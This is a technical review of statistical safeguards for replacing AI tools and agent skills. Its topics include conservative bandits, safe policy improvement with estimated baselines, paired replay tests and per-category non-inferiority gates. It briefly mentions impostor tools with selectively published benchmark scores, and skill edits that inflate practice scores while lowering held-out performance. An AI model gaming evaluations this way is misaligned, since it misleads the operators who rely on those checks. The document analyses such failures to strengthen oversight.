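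Similarity offers the only route that needs no run of the new tool. Sachdeva and colleagues show how to add it to a reweighted estimate. The supported choices count as before, and each unsupported choice contributes a predicted reward:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [π(a_i | x_i)/π_b(a_i | x_i) × r_i + Σ_{a unsupported} π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a)].

The prediction r̂ can come from any model. Its errors affect the estimate in proportion to how often the policy makes unsupported choices. Suppose a model predicts that E resolves 90% of refunds, but the true rate is 30%. A policy that sends all refunds to E then looks 0.06 better than it is, which is more than the loss the company accepts. More records of A to D would make the rest of the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't reveal the error either, because it measures only chance variation in the records,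 not errors in the prediction.

The operator can at least calculate how much error in the prediction is tolerable. E has to resolve at least 40% of refunds to keep the overall average at 0.76, so a prediction of 90% can be up to 50 points too high without breaking that floor. If refunds have their own floor of 76%, the prediction can be only 14 points too high. The operator is then relying on a specific assumption about E, which people who know the tool can dispute.

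Most offline methods generalise between situations but not between tools. For problems with continuous situations, Laroche and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both use records from nearby situations, but only if they involve the same action, so they exclude records of even a nearly identical tool. The pooling method of Engelen and colleagues could share records between tools B and E if the operator knew that they had exactly the same outcome probabilities. E's estimated success rate would then equal B's, so there would be a reason to choose E only if it had another known advantage, such as a lower price.

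The company can make a weaker assumption if it uses features of the tools. In the linear model of Kazerouni and colleagues, all options share the same feature weights. The features might include a tool's price, speed and score on a public benchmark, and whether it can look up an order. The company would estimate the weights from logged data on tools A to D and apply them to tool E.

This requires the old tools to vary enough in every feature that matters for E. If none of them can issue a payment and E can, the log contains no information about the value of that ability. The features must also capture everything relevant about a tool, except perhaps a small part specific to that tool. Two tools with the same price, speed and benchmark score can still differ greatly in how well they handle the company's refunds.

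The log allows only a rough check of the second condition. The company can hide the records of one old tool, predict its success rate from the others, and repeat this for each tool. With four tools, it gets only four prediction errors, however many tasks the log contains. If E is a typical member of the same group, the chance that its error exceeds the largest of the four is about one in five. Lowering that chance to 5% would require 19 old tools.

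An unvetted tool may not be typical. Its supplier writes the description and may choose which benchmark scores to publish, and the tool could be an impostor like those Chen and colleagues studied. Predictions from features are safer for deciding which of several new tools to try first, since a wrong guess then harms only the tasks in a limited trial.

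## What remains of the guarantees when the baseline is estimated

The loss budgets in the earlier sections assume that the operator knows the baseline's average reward, μ0. Most of the offline methods assume that the operator knows the baseline's rule, which is the probability that it chose each tool in each situation. Often the operator has only a log. An operator who doesn't know μ0 can't calculate the floor. If the rule is unknown, SPIBB has no exact probabilities to copy where records are few, and reweighting has none to divide by.

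If the old router still runs, the operator can easily recover the rule by giving it a task and seeing what it chooses. The operator has to estimate the rule if staff picked the tools by hand or nobody kept the old settings. Querying the router doesn't reveal μ0, because μ0 depends on how real tasks turn out.

### Learning the default's average during the run

Wu and colleagues adapt Conservative UCB to an unknown μ0 by giving the default confidence bounds like those of the candidates. Before a trial of candidate J on task t, the lowest plausible budget is now

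ξ′ = Σ T_i λ_i + λ_J + (T_0 − (1 − α)t) θ_0.

The sum runs over the candidates. T_i is the number of tasks that candidate i has handled so far, and λ_i is its lower bound. T_0 is the number of default tasks, and θ_0 is the upper bound on the default's average.

The bracket is negative when the default has handled less than a fraction 1 − α of all tasks. The candidates must then earn what the default would have earned on the rest of that fraction, and θ_0 is the cautious estimate of that amount. If the default has handled at least a fraction 1 − α, its tasks alone keep the total at or above the floor, because T_0μ0 ≥ (1 − α)μ0t for any value of μ0.

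The first trials therefore need no estimate of μ0. While the algorithm credits a candidate with zero, the check reduces to T_0 ≥ (1 − α)t, so the early trials come on the same schedule as when μ0 is known, even if the default resolves only 30% of its tasks.

The estimate starts to matter once the candidate's lower bound λ rises above zero and its tasks begin to replace default tasks. With a single candidate, trial number m can take place as soon as

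αt ≥ m(1 − λ/θ_0).

If the company knows μ0, θ_0 is 0.80. If it has to learn μ0 from the default tasks in the run, θ_0 is higher and the trials come later. For the tool that resolves 90% of tasks, with the narrower bounds used earlier, the 100th trial comes around task 700 instead of 480. The default handles about 1,400 tasks in total instead of 400, and the tool takes over completely around task 2,900 instead of 550. The company gives up about 140 resolved tasks instead of 40.

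Wu and colleagues prove that the modified algorithm still meets the constraint after every task with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its regret is of the same order. In the term for the regret added by the floor, the constant rises from 6 to 7. The bound grows by more than this in the example, because it also contains a separate term, 4L/Δ0, for learning that the default is not the best option. In their simulations, the version without μ0 did only slightly worse. The version given μ0 kept a small advantage even when there was no floor, since any bandit algorithm does better when given one option's average.

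A log can shorten the learning phase. With 10,000 logged tasks, the 95% margin is ±0.014, so θ_0 starts at about 0.814 and the default has to handle only about 450 tasks. This works only if the log is a fair sample of what the default would earn now.

### When the baseline's reward varies by task

If rewards depend on the task, the algorithm has to estimate what the baseline would have earned on the particular tasks that went to a candidate. Kazerouni and colleagues do this in a second version of their algorithm, CLUCB2. It allows a trial if

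(reward on candidate tasks) + α × (reward on default tasks) ≥ (1 − α) × (what the baseline would have earned on the candidate tasks).

CLUCB2 uses the lowest plausible values on the left side of its check and the highest on the right. It takes the worst case for each of the three terms separately, so the check is stricter than any single set of weights would require. Its confidence set also uses the results of default tasks, which the original algorithm left out.

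The constraint still holds with high probability after every task, and the regret still grows at the same rate. However, the fixed amount of regret that the constraint adds is larger. The denominator of this term was αrl(αrl + Δl), where rl is the baseline's lowest expected reward and Δl is its smallest gap to the best option. The denominator is now (αrl)², so a larger gap no longer reduces the added regret. With αrl = 0.04 and a gap of 0.10, this change makes the term 3.5 times as large, and larger constants increase it further.

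CLUCB2 also needs more information than the term "unknown baseline" suggests. The operator has to supply rl, and the algorithm has to know which option the baseline would have chosen on every task. Old logs help only in part because, as Kazerouni and colleagues point out, data from the baseline may determine the weights only "in a limited subspace". In the four-feature example for account questions and refunds, a log of the old configuration gives that configuration's two success rates but not the new one's.

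### A biased estimate of the floor

Confidence bounds allow for chance but not for a log that is wrong on average. Suppose the log puts the baseline at μ0 − b, and the algorithm treats this figure as exact. The candidate handles a share q of all tasks, where q is at least α. The safety check then guarantees only that the candidate contributes (q − α)(μ0 − b) per task, averaged over all tasks. The default contributes (1 − q)μ0. Together they earn at least

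(1 − α)μ0 − (q − α)b.

The average can therefore be (q − α)b below the true floor. This shortfall is zero at q = α, which is why the first trials need no estimate. It grows as the candidate takes over. At q = 1, the loss that the company really tolerates is

α + (1 − α)b/μ0.

If the success rate estimated from the log is 0.76 but the true rate is 0.80, then b = 0.04 and the tolerated loss rises from 5% to 9.75%. The company believes it is protecting 95% of its old performance, which would be a floor of 0.76, but the actual floor is 0.722, which allows another 38 failures in every 1,000 tasks.

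More records from the same log make this worse, because they make the company more confident in the wrong estimate, 0.76. With 1,000 records, the upper confidence bound is 0.76 + 0.043 = 0.803, which happens to cover the true rate. With 10,000 records the bound falls to 0.774, and with a million it falls to 0.761, both below the true rate.

Overestimating the baseline is safer but blocks useful tools. If the estimate from the log is 0.84, the floor rises to 0.798, which prevents a tool that resolves 79% from taking over, although that tool is well above the true floor. An operator who suspects an error of up to 0.04 in either direction could add 0.04 to the estimate, but that would use up nearly the whole tolerated loss.

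### Estimating the rule

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, ask whether SPIBB still works when the operator has the log but not the rule that produced it. They estimate the rule by counting. If tool A handled 600 of 1,000 logged refunds, its estimated probability for refunds is 0.60. They give every tool the same probability in situations that never occur in the log.

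That last convention is risky with an unvetted tool. If the list has five tools, including a new one, the new tool would receive a fifth of the tasks in every unseen situation, whereas ordinary SPIBB would never use it. The operator should leave new tools off the list at this stage.

Their main theorem starts from any algorithm that, given the true rule, loses at most ζ with probability at least 1 − δ. With the estimated rule, the loss is at most

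ζ + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)) √((3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Rmax is the largest reward in one step, |X| the number of situations and |A| the number of tools. N is the number of trajectories, which are complete records of a task from the first choice to the last. A few very long trajectories do not help much, because later situations in a trajectory depend on earlier ones.

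For the router with 20 situations and 5 tools, δ′ = 0.025 gives these added margins:

| Trajectories in the log | Added margin, as a share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% |

Reducing the added margin to the 0.04 that the support company tolerates would take about 393,000 trajectories and leave nothing for ζ. No setting of the algorithm can reduce the margin because, as Simão and colleagues explain, one could otherwise take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy. The margin also grows with the square root of the number of tools. With 100 tools and 10,000 trajectories, it exceeds the maximum value, so the bound guarantees nothing.

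### Two steps in the proof

The proof splits the possible loss into two parts. One compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, and the other compares the estimated baseline with the true one.

To bound the loss relative to the estimated baseline, Simão and colleagues apply the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had generated the data. They argue that it is more likely to have produced these data than the true baseline. But the original guarantee applies to a baseline fixed before the data were collected, and the estimated baseline depends on the data.

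The difference matters for a contrived algorithm that returns a terrible policy if the tools' shares in the log exactly match the baseline's probabilities, and returns the baseline otherwise. If the baseline picks between two tools with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the log has 1,000 records, the probability of an exact match is about 2.6%, so the algorithm is safe at δ = 0.05. If the algorithm instead receives the baseline estimated from the log, the match is certain and it always returns the terrible policy. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every safe algorithm, although it is stated that way.

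SPIBB does not have this problem, and there is a simple fix for a router that makes one choice per task. SPIBB gives each tool with few records the same probability as the estimated baseline does, so those tools cancel out of the comparison and only tools with many records remain. Their average rewards are reliable whichever rule the operator compares, provided the log contains everything that influenced the choice.

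The proof compares the estimated baseline with the true one by how often each would visit every pair of situation and tool. It adds the two baselines' distances from the log. A standard inequality limits the true baseline's distance. For the estimated baseline, Simão and colleagues point to a "positive correlation". They argue, without proof, that because its rule comes from this log, it should be closer to this log than to an independent one of the same size.

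The claim is correct when each task involves only one choice. The estimated rule reproduces the tool shares in each logged situation exactly, so it can differ from the log only in how often each situation occurs. The true baseline differs from the log in both the frequency of situations and the tool shares. For tasks with several steps, the claim is plausible but still needs a proof, because an early choice changes which situations come later.

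The bound is also very loose for one-choice tasks. In the refund example, the log held 1,000 records and the four tools resolved between 50% and 92% of cases. The estimate of each tool's share would typically be off by at most one or two percentage points, so the average success rate under the estimated rule would differ from the true one by about 0.002. For a simple router, not knowing the rule is a small problem as long as the rule depended only on information in the log.

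### The estimated rule in experiments

Simão and colleagues first tested small random environments with 50 situations and 4 actions, using 250,000 runs per setting. On average, SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated rule than with the true one. They suggest that random errors in the estimate can help, because the policy benefits where the errors happen to favour a good action, and the algorithm tries to avoid situations where they favour a bad one. The worst 1% of results were clearly lower with the estimated rule when the logs were very small, but about the same from around 100 trajectories.

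A harder test used a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Exact situations can't be counted in that setting, so a neural network learned the baseline's rule from the log. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average, while the network's imitation scored 1.47 when it learned from 3,000 recorded steps and 1.88 with 10,000. The table shows how the improved policies did over 1,000 datasets of each size.

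| Method | Rule | Better than the baseline, 3,000 steps | Better than the baseline, 10,000 steps | Worst 1% scored below, 3,000 steps | Worst 1% scored below, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 92.8% | 99.2% | 1.90 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB | Estimated | 58.2% | 97.3% | 1.43 | 2.15 |
| Soft version | Known | 99.0% | 100.0% | 2.31 | 2.82 |
| Soft version | Estimated | 76.0% | 99.6% | 1.71 | 2.47 |

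With 10,000 steps, using the estimated rule did little harm. With 3,000, SPIBB failed to beat the old policy in about four runs out of ten, a failure rate too high to call safe. It still did far better than standard deep reinforcement learning without a baseline, which beat the old policy in 0.1% of runs on the small datasets and 7.6% on the larger ones.

These tests were easier than real use in two ways. Simão and colleagues could try different thresholds in the simulator before choosing one, which an operator cannot do with customers. The baseline also chose its actions using only information in the log.

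### Errors that more records do not remove

Three common faults in logs can produce a bias as large as the one calculated above.

Drift can make the estimated baseline wrong. Suppose the company's log comes from the weeks after a holiday, when 30% of tasks were refunds instead of the usual 10%. The old configuration resolves 82% of account questions and 62% of refunds, so its overall rate in the log is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 in a normal month. Because the log records each task's category, the company can correct this error by weighting the categories according to current traffic. It cannot correct for unrecorded changes, such as harder questions within the same category or an update to the model behind the old configuration.

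Selective logging can also bias the estimated baseline. Suppose the company learns whether it resolved a task only from a survey, which is answered by 40% of customers whose task was resolved and 50% of the others. If the true success rate is 80%, then out of 1,000 customers, 320 report success and 100 report failure. The estimated rate is therefore 76%, and collecting a million more surveys would not correct the error.

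Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, built a realistic case from 11 million records of mobile advertisements. They trained a model to predict clicks and let it choose one of ten advertisements 30,000 times. The log contained only the advertisements that this model had rated highest. They trained six new models on the log and compared them all twice, on a held-out part of the log and on a fair sample of advertisements.

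On the log, the model already in use had the highest prediction error, 0.666, compared with 0.566 to 0.579 for the six new models. On the fair sample, it had the lowest, 0.394, compared with 0.640 to 1.063 for the new ones. The likely reason for the reversal is that a model's top choices include many advertisements it has overrated, which raises its error on a log of those choices. In simulated live use, the new model that looked best on the log consistently did worse than the methods that kept learning.

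The remaining fault arises when staff choose a tool for reasons the log does not record. Suppose half of all refunds are hard, and staff can tell which ones but don't write it down. They send 90% of hard refunds to tool A and 90% of easy ones to tool B.

| Tool | Easy refunds resolved | Hard refunds resolved | Success rate in the log | Success rate if it handled all refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
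| A | 96% | 72% | 74.4% | 84% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

The staff resolve 80.2% of refunds this way. Tool A is better on both kinds, but B looks better in the log. With enough records, SPIBB would send every refund to B and estimate that 86% would be resolved. The actual figure would be 70%, well below the floor.

Falling back on the estimated rule does not restore the old performance either. In the log, each tool handled half of the refunds, so the estimated rule picks a tool at random and resolves 77%. It lacks the staff's knowledge of which refunds were hard. The theorem of Simão and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the old rule depended only on the recorded situation.

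### An allowance for the gap between replay and live use

If the operator cannot remove a bias, it can require a larger gain before it admits a candidate. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee for stock control. A language model writes new rules for ordering goods, and the system replays past demand to calculate what each rule would have cost. The gain is how much a rule would have saved over a trusted reference rule on the same demand.

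Let ξ be the largest possible difference between a rule's average gain in replay and its average gain in later use. The system admits a new rule only if the lower confidence bound on its average replay gain is at least ξ. If the bound holds, the true average replay gain is at least ξ, so the average gain in later use is at least zero.

The same condition could work for the support company. Suppose a candidate resolves 5 percentage points more of the old tasks than the old configuration, with a margin of 2 points. The lower bound is 3 points, so the candidate will be no worse than the old configuration as long as ξ is at most 3 points. If the company accepts a loss of 4 points, ξ can be as large as 7 points.

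If all tasks become harder, both configurations get worse, but the difference between them may hardly change. The inaccurate baseline figure of 0.76 would therefore matter less if we compared gains than if we compared a candidate with an old average.

ξ depends on the future, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from earlier periods. They measure the gap between the gain that replay predicted and the gain that followed in each period, then take a high value from these gaps. If the coming period is like 19 past ones, the chance that its gap exceeds the largest of those 19 is one in twenty. A company that has changed its tools only twice has little data for this estimate, and an unprecedented change in traffic would break the guarantee.

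The allowance also adds 2ξ in every period to the proven limit on how far the chosen rule can fall short of the best safe rule. More replay data shrink the terms that account for chance but do not reduce this one.

In a test on 30 retail cases, the system used a year of data to choose a rule for the next 30 days. It beat the strongest classical rule in 20 cases. Huang and colleagues made practical adjustments for ξ and for short replay periods, so this result shows that the method can be useful but does not test the proven guarantee.

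### Using the log only as a starting point

Sentenac and colleagues combine a log with live learning. They argue that the safest choice for a short run is the option with the highest lower bound, because there is no time to benefit from experiments. For a long run, UCB is better because it will find good options that the log hardly covers. Their algorithm, OTO ("offline-to-online"), switches between the two using a budget modelled on the one in Conservative UCB.

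OTO does not need μ0. It takes the best lower bound in the log, subtracts a small allowance, and uses the result as its benchmark. The allowance is cβ, where c sets how freely the algorithm may experiment and

β = (Σ √m_i/m) √(2 ln(K/δ)).

Here m_i is the number of records of option i, m is the size of the log and K is the number of options. β measures how uncertain the old policy's value is, given the log. With high probability, the average reward over a run of known length is at most (1 + c)β below the old policy's.

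Unlike SPIBB, OTO can try a tool with no records, but its guarantee is weak when the log is small. With the 1,000 logged refunds, tools A to D, a new tool E, a run of 10,000 tasks and a total error probability of 5%, β is about 0.30. If c = 0.2, the average could be 0.36 below the old one. Reducing this gap to 0.04 would take about 79,000 logged refunds with the same mix of tools.

The loss can also come all at once, because OTO's budget includes what the cautious choice should earn on the remaining tasks. OTO can therefore experiment heavily at the beginning and recover later. Partway through the run, the total may be much lower than the final guarantee suggests.

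In the advertising simulation, when one of the new models was better than the old one, the cautious method did better than UCB in runs of 3,000 rounds but worse in runs of 300,000. When the old model was the best, the cautious method did better at both lengths. With c set to 0.3 or 1, OTO performed close to the better of the two methods in each case.

The proof assumes that logged and live rewards for each option come from the same distribution. The advertising log met this condition for the old model's click rate, since it recorded what happened when that model chose. It was misleading only as a test of the other models. If rewards have drifted since they were logged, or the log leaves out some outcomes, OTO would start with a wrong benchmark.

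### Running the baseline on a random share of live tasks

The most direct remedy is to keep the old configuration running and send it a random share of current tasks. Both configurations then run at the same time, so drift affects both. Random assignment also balances easy and hard tasks between them, including differences that nobody records. The old router or staff keep making their own choices, so the company does not have to estimate their rule. If outcomes come from a survey, though, the company still has to find out what happened to customers who did not answer.

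Conservative UCB does not provide this comparison by itself, because it uses the default mostly at the beginning. In the example with an unknown μ0, the default handles roughly 1,400 tasks, all within the first 2,900. After that, the estimate of μ0 stays fixed even if the tasks change. The company also has to reserve a random share of tasks for the default for as long as it relies on the floor.

The loss from reserving tasks for the old configuration depends on how much better the new one is. If the new one resolves 90% of tasks and the old one 80%, each reserved task means 0.10 fewer resolved tasks on average. Estimating the old rate to within 0.04 takes about 1,150 tasks, so about 115 fewer are resolved, whatever share the company reserves. The share only changes how long the estimate takes. At 1,000 tasks a day, reserving 5% takes 23 days and reserving 50% takes about 2.3. If the new configuration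 is worse than the old one, reserving tasks increases the number resolved.

An estimated baseline also makes a candidate harder to approve. To be cautious, the company should compare the candidate's lower bound with 95% of the baseline's upper bound. With 1,150 baseline tasks, that upper bound is about 0.84, so the candidate's lower bound has to exceed 0.798 instead of 0.76. A tool that resolves 90% of tasks can pass after about 180 tasks. A tool that resolves 82% needs about 3,800, compared with about 510 if μ0 were known. A tool that resolves 79% is above the true floor of 0.76 but cannot pass until the company has collected many more baseline tasks.

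Rare categories take the longest to sample. Only 100 of the 1,000 daily tasks are refunds, so a 5% share gives the baseline five refund tasks a day, and collecting 1,150 takes 230 days. The company could finish in 23 days by reserving half of all refund tasks for the baseline. But if the new configuration would have raised the refund rate from 62% to 92%, about 345 of those 1,150 customers would miss a refund that it could have given them.

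## Testing old and new configurations on the same tasks

The company can do much of the comparison between the old and new configurations before the new one handles any customer's task. In a paired replay test, it runs both configurations on stored past tasks and compares their results on each task. Customers do not receive the test answers, and the company gets a comparison that a log cannot provide.

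Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed, because a hard task is usually hard for both configurations. Suppose each configuration resolves 80% of tasks and their results differ on 10%. The variance of the difference is then 0.10 per task. If each ran on a separate random sample, the variance would be 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and each configuration would need 3.2 times as many tasks for the same precision.

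Language models give different answers on different runs, so some changes in a replay are due to chance. If every task has an 80% chance of success, two runs of the same configuration will show a regression (a task solved before and failed after) on an average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of tasks. The company needs several runs per task or a statistical test that accounts for chance.

### Why a higher average is not enough

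A common rule is to keep a change if it raises the average score on the stored tasks. This rule would allow the configuration described earlier, which raises the success rate on account questions from 80% to 85% but lowers it on refunds from 80% to 40%. On 1,000 stored tasks with the usual mix, that configuration fails at least 40 refunds that the old one solved.

The rule also favours candidates that score well by chance. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the old configuration, but each gets a different result on 40 of 200 stored tasks. Each measured difference has a standard error of √40/200, or 3.2 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of the ten will look about 4.9 points better than the old configuration on average.

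The stored tasks must also be ones that nobody used to build the candidate. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied agents that improve their own "skills", written instructions or code that an agent loads before a task. Of 21 skills that raised the score on practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. One edit told the agent to always create a summary file, where the skill had previously told it to create one only when required. The edit raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

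An edit's effect is hard to predict without running it. When a language model judged 45 proposed edits from their text alone, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the real effect on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical programming tasks.

### Counting wins and regressions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replace the average rule with a statistical gate for edited skills. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts the wins, w, which only the new version solves, and the regressions, ℓ, which only the old version solves. Tasks with the same result for both drop out. The gate admits the edit if it meets three conditions:

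1. The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is above zero. The weight λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to offset one regression.
2. The probability of at least w wins among the w + ℓ differing tasks is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, if each of these tasks is a win with probability λ/(1 + λ).
3. The regressions make up no more than a share τ of the tasks that the old version solved.

Otherwise the old version stays. With λ = 1, the second condition is the exact McNemar test, which treats each differing task as a fair coin toss. Five wins and three regressions raise the average, but the probability of five or more heads in eight tosses is 93/256, or 0.36. Eight wins and no regressions give 1/256, or 0.004. With λ = 2, the same eight wins give 0.039, and five wins without a regression are no longer enough. (The formula in the paper leaves out the observed number of wins, but its explanation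 fits only if the formula includes it.)

The configuration that halves the refund rate has at least 45 wins and 40 regressions. With those minimum counts, the probability at λ = 1 is about 0.33, so the gate rejects it. But a configuration that resolves 95% of account questions and 40% of refunds could have 135 wins and 40 regressions. It would pass even at λ = 2, with a probability of about 0.002, and would regress on only 5% of the tasks solved before. The gate, like a floor on the total, does not protect refunds separately.

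Wang and colleagues compared their gate with the average rule on five benchmarks and four language models, using the same method to propose edits. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Benchmark | Regressions with the average rule | Regressions with SAGE | Gain in final score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 13.6–16.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 1.7–3.7 |
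| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 2.4–8.4 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 10.3–16.9 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 1.6–11.5 |

SAGE had a lower regression rate than the average rule in 19 of the 20 settings and the same rate in the other. Part of this reduction is built in, because the gate rejects edits for these same regressions, so the final scores are better evidence. They rose in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average, with 6.2 from the paired comparison and 2.5 from the statistical test. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the risk of regressions. That fits the results on LiveMath and OfficeQA but not SpreadsheetBench, where regressions were frequent and the gains small.

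The gate works only with right-or-wrong results, not graded scores. It does not account for the size of an improvement, and the operator has to tune λ, τ and the significance level. Its error rate applies to a single comparison, but the gate reuses the same stored tasks for many edits.

### Better, or not worse by more than a margin

SAGE's second condition is a superiority test, which checks whether the new version is better. The company's floor requires only non-inferiority, meaning that the new configuration is not worse by more than a set margin, here 0.04. A tool that is as good as the old one and half the price satisfies the floor but can pass a superiority test only by luck.

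*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) applies non-inferiority to each category, or "slice", of tasks. It distinguishes three release rules that are easy to confuse. Let D be the measured difference between the new and old versions, σ its standard error, ε the tolerated loss and z = 1.645 for a 5% error rate. In a simulation with 512 tasks per category, the new version was 2.2 points worse in one category, slightly beyond the tolerance of 2 points, and 8 points better in all the others. The last two columns show how often each rule allowed this harmful version to be released.

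| Rule | Condition in each category | One category | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D ≥ −ε | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | D + zσ ≥ −ε | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | D − zσ ≥ −ε | 2.9% | 2.6% |

An operator who releases a change because the tests found no significant regression is using the second rule. With less data, σ is larger and a change passes more easily. Checking more categories also makes it easier to pass, because the simulated rule then used a stricter threshold for declaring harm.

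The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. A version that performs too badly in one category can be accepted only if it passes that category's test, and the chance of that is at most 5% regardless of the number of categories. Adding categories does make good candidates more likely to be rejected, because each category is another chance to fail.

If a candidate fails, the system keeps the old version unchanged, which requires no evidence because the old version is the baseline for comparison. A candidate can pass while being slightly worse in every category, so a company that wants an improvement must also run a superiority test on the overall average.

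The amount of data needed is the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues give a number of tasks per category that is always sufficient:

n = (W²/(2γ²)) (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))².

Here W is the range of possible differences, which is 2 for rewards between 0 and 1. K is the number of categories, α is the error probability (not the tolerated loss), β is the accepted chance of rejecting a good candidate, and γ is the candidate's true distance above the limit. Suppose a new configuration is exactly as good as the old one on account questions and refunds, so γ = 0.04. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the formula gives about 13,200 stored tasks per category. If the two configurations differ on only 10% of tasks, a normal approximation gives about 540, but its error rate is only approximate.

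Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on small neural networks that read handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and tolerated a loss of 3 percentage points. In one experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, yet no candidate passed in any run. With 36 images, the confidence bound subtracts about 41 points from the measured difference, so even a perfect candidate could not have passed against a 95% success rate.

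### A bank's floor for each category

The Canadian bank BMO uses a language-model agent to audit the income documents, tax forms and financial statements in mortgage applications. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank updates the agent's written skills. A language model proposes revisions based on reviewers' corrections, and the system runs each revised version on stored cases before it can go live.

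Cases fall into three categories: general cases, cases where the agent had invented information, and special cases that the policies do not cover. A revision has to keep at least 95% of the starting pass rate in each category. In one run, 4 of 9 candidates fell below this threshold in at least one category and were rejected, although each beat a version already under consideration on overall accuracy and cost.

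That run used only 40 cases, or 13 to 14 per category, so losing a single case in a category exceeds a 5% tolerance. Shu and colleagues also tried a tolerance of 0%, which at this size is practically the same rule. The final versions passed 76.2% and 74.8% of the test cases, so the difference between the two settings is probably due to chance.

Even the main experiment's 70 cases per category are too few to tell reliably whether a loss is within a 5% tolerance. At a pass rate of 80%, the tolerated loss is 4 percentage points, while the standard error of the pass rate is √(0.16/70), or 4.8 points. Testing both versions on the same cases helps only a little. ESCROW's final version and the strongest competing method got different results on 37 of 210 test cases, or 17.6%. If an old and a new version's results differ as often, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is √(0.176/70),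 or 5.0 points.

A revision exactly as good as the old version would then fail the check in a given category about 24% of the time, and in at least one of three categories more than half the time. A revision that is truly 8 points worse in a category would pass there about 18% of the time. A non-inferiority test with an 80% chance of admitting an equally good revision would need about 680 cases per category. Shu and colleagues report that running the agent on every case is by far the largest cost and limits them to a few hundred cases.

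Two further details weaken the floor:

- The starting skills passed 66% of general test cases, 4% of those with invented information and none of the special ones. If they did about as badly on the cases used for the check, the floor protected only the general category.
- A case counts as passed if any of three runs succeeds. If each case's chance of success in one run fell from 90% to 65%, the pass rate would fall only from 99.9% to 95.7%, which is within the tolerance.

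The resulting skills nevertheless passed 80.0% of 210 unseen cases, compared with 71.0% for the strongest competitor and 60.0% for skills edited by experts. They had 28 wins and 9 losses against the strongest competitor, which gives p = 0.0026 in a two-sided exact test. Under SAGE's rule with λ = 2, the same counts would give p ≈ 0.16 and fail.

ESCROW also keeps a growing pool of solved cases and adds a sample of them to every later check. Shu and colleagues measured the pool's effect by replaying four successive 15-day periods of production feedback, with 210 cases each. Without the pool, the pass rate on all cases used so far fell from 0.857 after the first round to 0.70 after the fourth, while with it the rate stayed at about 0.84. The pool made little difference on unseen cases. The final rates there were 0.833 and 0.800, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The pool therefore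 protects known fixes, but the experiment does not show that it protects performance in general.

### Executable tests from past runs

An agent can answer one task correctly using steps that will fail on another. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that gives a search skill a better ranking method but drops the step that removes duplicate passages. The answers stay the same on searches without duplicates. The paper's system, SRT, catches such changes with tests that check the agent's steps as well as its final answers.

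In SRT, a language model writes eight tests for each skill from records of up to 64 past runs. Some check the answer, some check that certain steps were taken, and others check for mistakes seen in failed runs. SRT admits an edit that passes all eight. It rejects an edit immediately if it fails more than four critical tests, and otherwise allows up to three repairs. The tests stay fixed during repair. When the system instead wrote new tests to suit each repaired version, 24% of the versions admitted after repair worsened performance on old tasks, compared with 9% under fixed tests.

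Across three benchmarks and four methods of proposing edits, SRT raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points. It lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, because it also blocked some useful edits.

Yi and colleagues prove that an admitted edit to one skill can lower the average reward on old tasks by at most the share of those tasks that the tests do not cover. With 86% covered, the limit is 0.14, more than three times what the support company tolerates. The proof assumes that covered tasks still work whenever the tests pass, but in the experiments a covered task got worse after 4.0% of admitted edits, compared with 18% for an uncovered task. Covered tasks accounted for 58% of the total loss because there were more of them.

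Passing eight tests is weak evidence about average performance. An edit that broke 10% of a skill's uses would still pass all eight 43% of the time if the tests were sampled at random from all the skill's uses.

### Admitting a new specialist

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to adding a member to a pool. Its router gives each task a shared skill and at most one specialist skill. Before admitting a new specialist, *EvoMoSkill* checks that the router sends the specialist enough tasks of the intended kind and, among the tasks checked, none of any other kind. It then runs the old and new systems three times on each task the specialist would serve.

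The new specialist has to pass four checks:

- It must gain enough successes, with few stable regressions. A stable regression is a task that succeeds in all three old runs and fails in all three new ones.
- The gain must also hold against the old system's past success rate, in case the old system was unlucky this time.
- The gain must appear in enough of the three rounds of runs.
- The new system must do well enough on separate validation tasks.

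Feng and colleagues retrained the system with one check removed or weakened at a time, on three benchmarks with three models each.

| Change | Average change in test score | Settings with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
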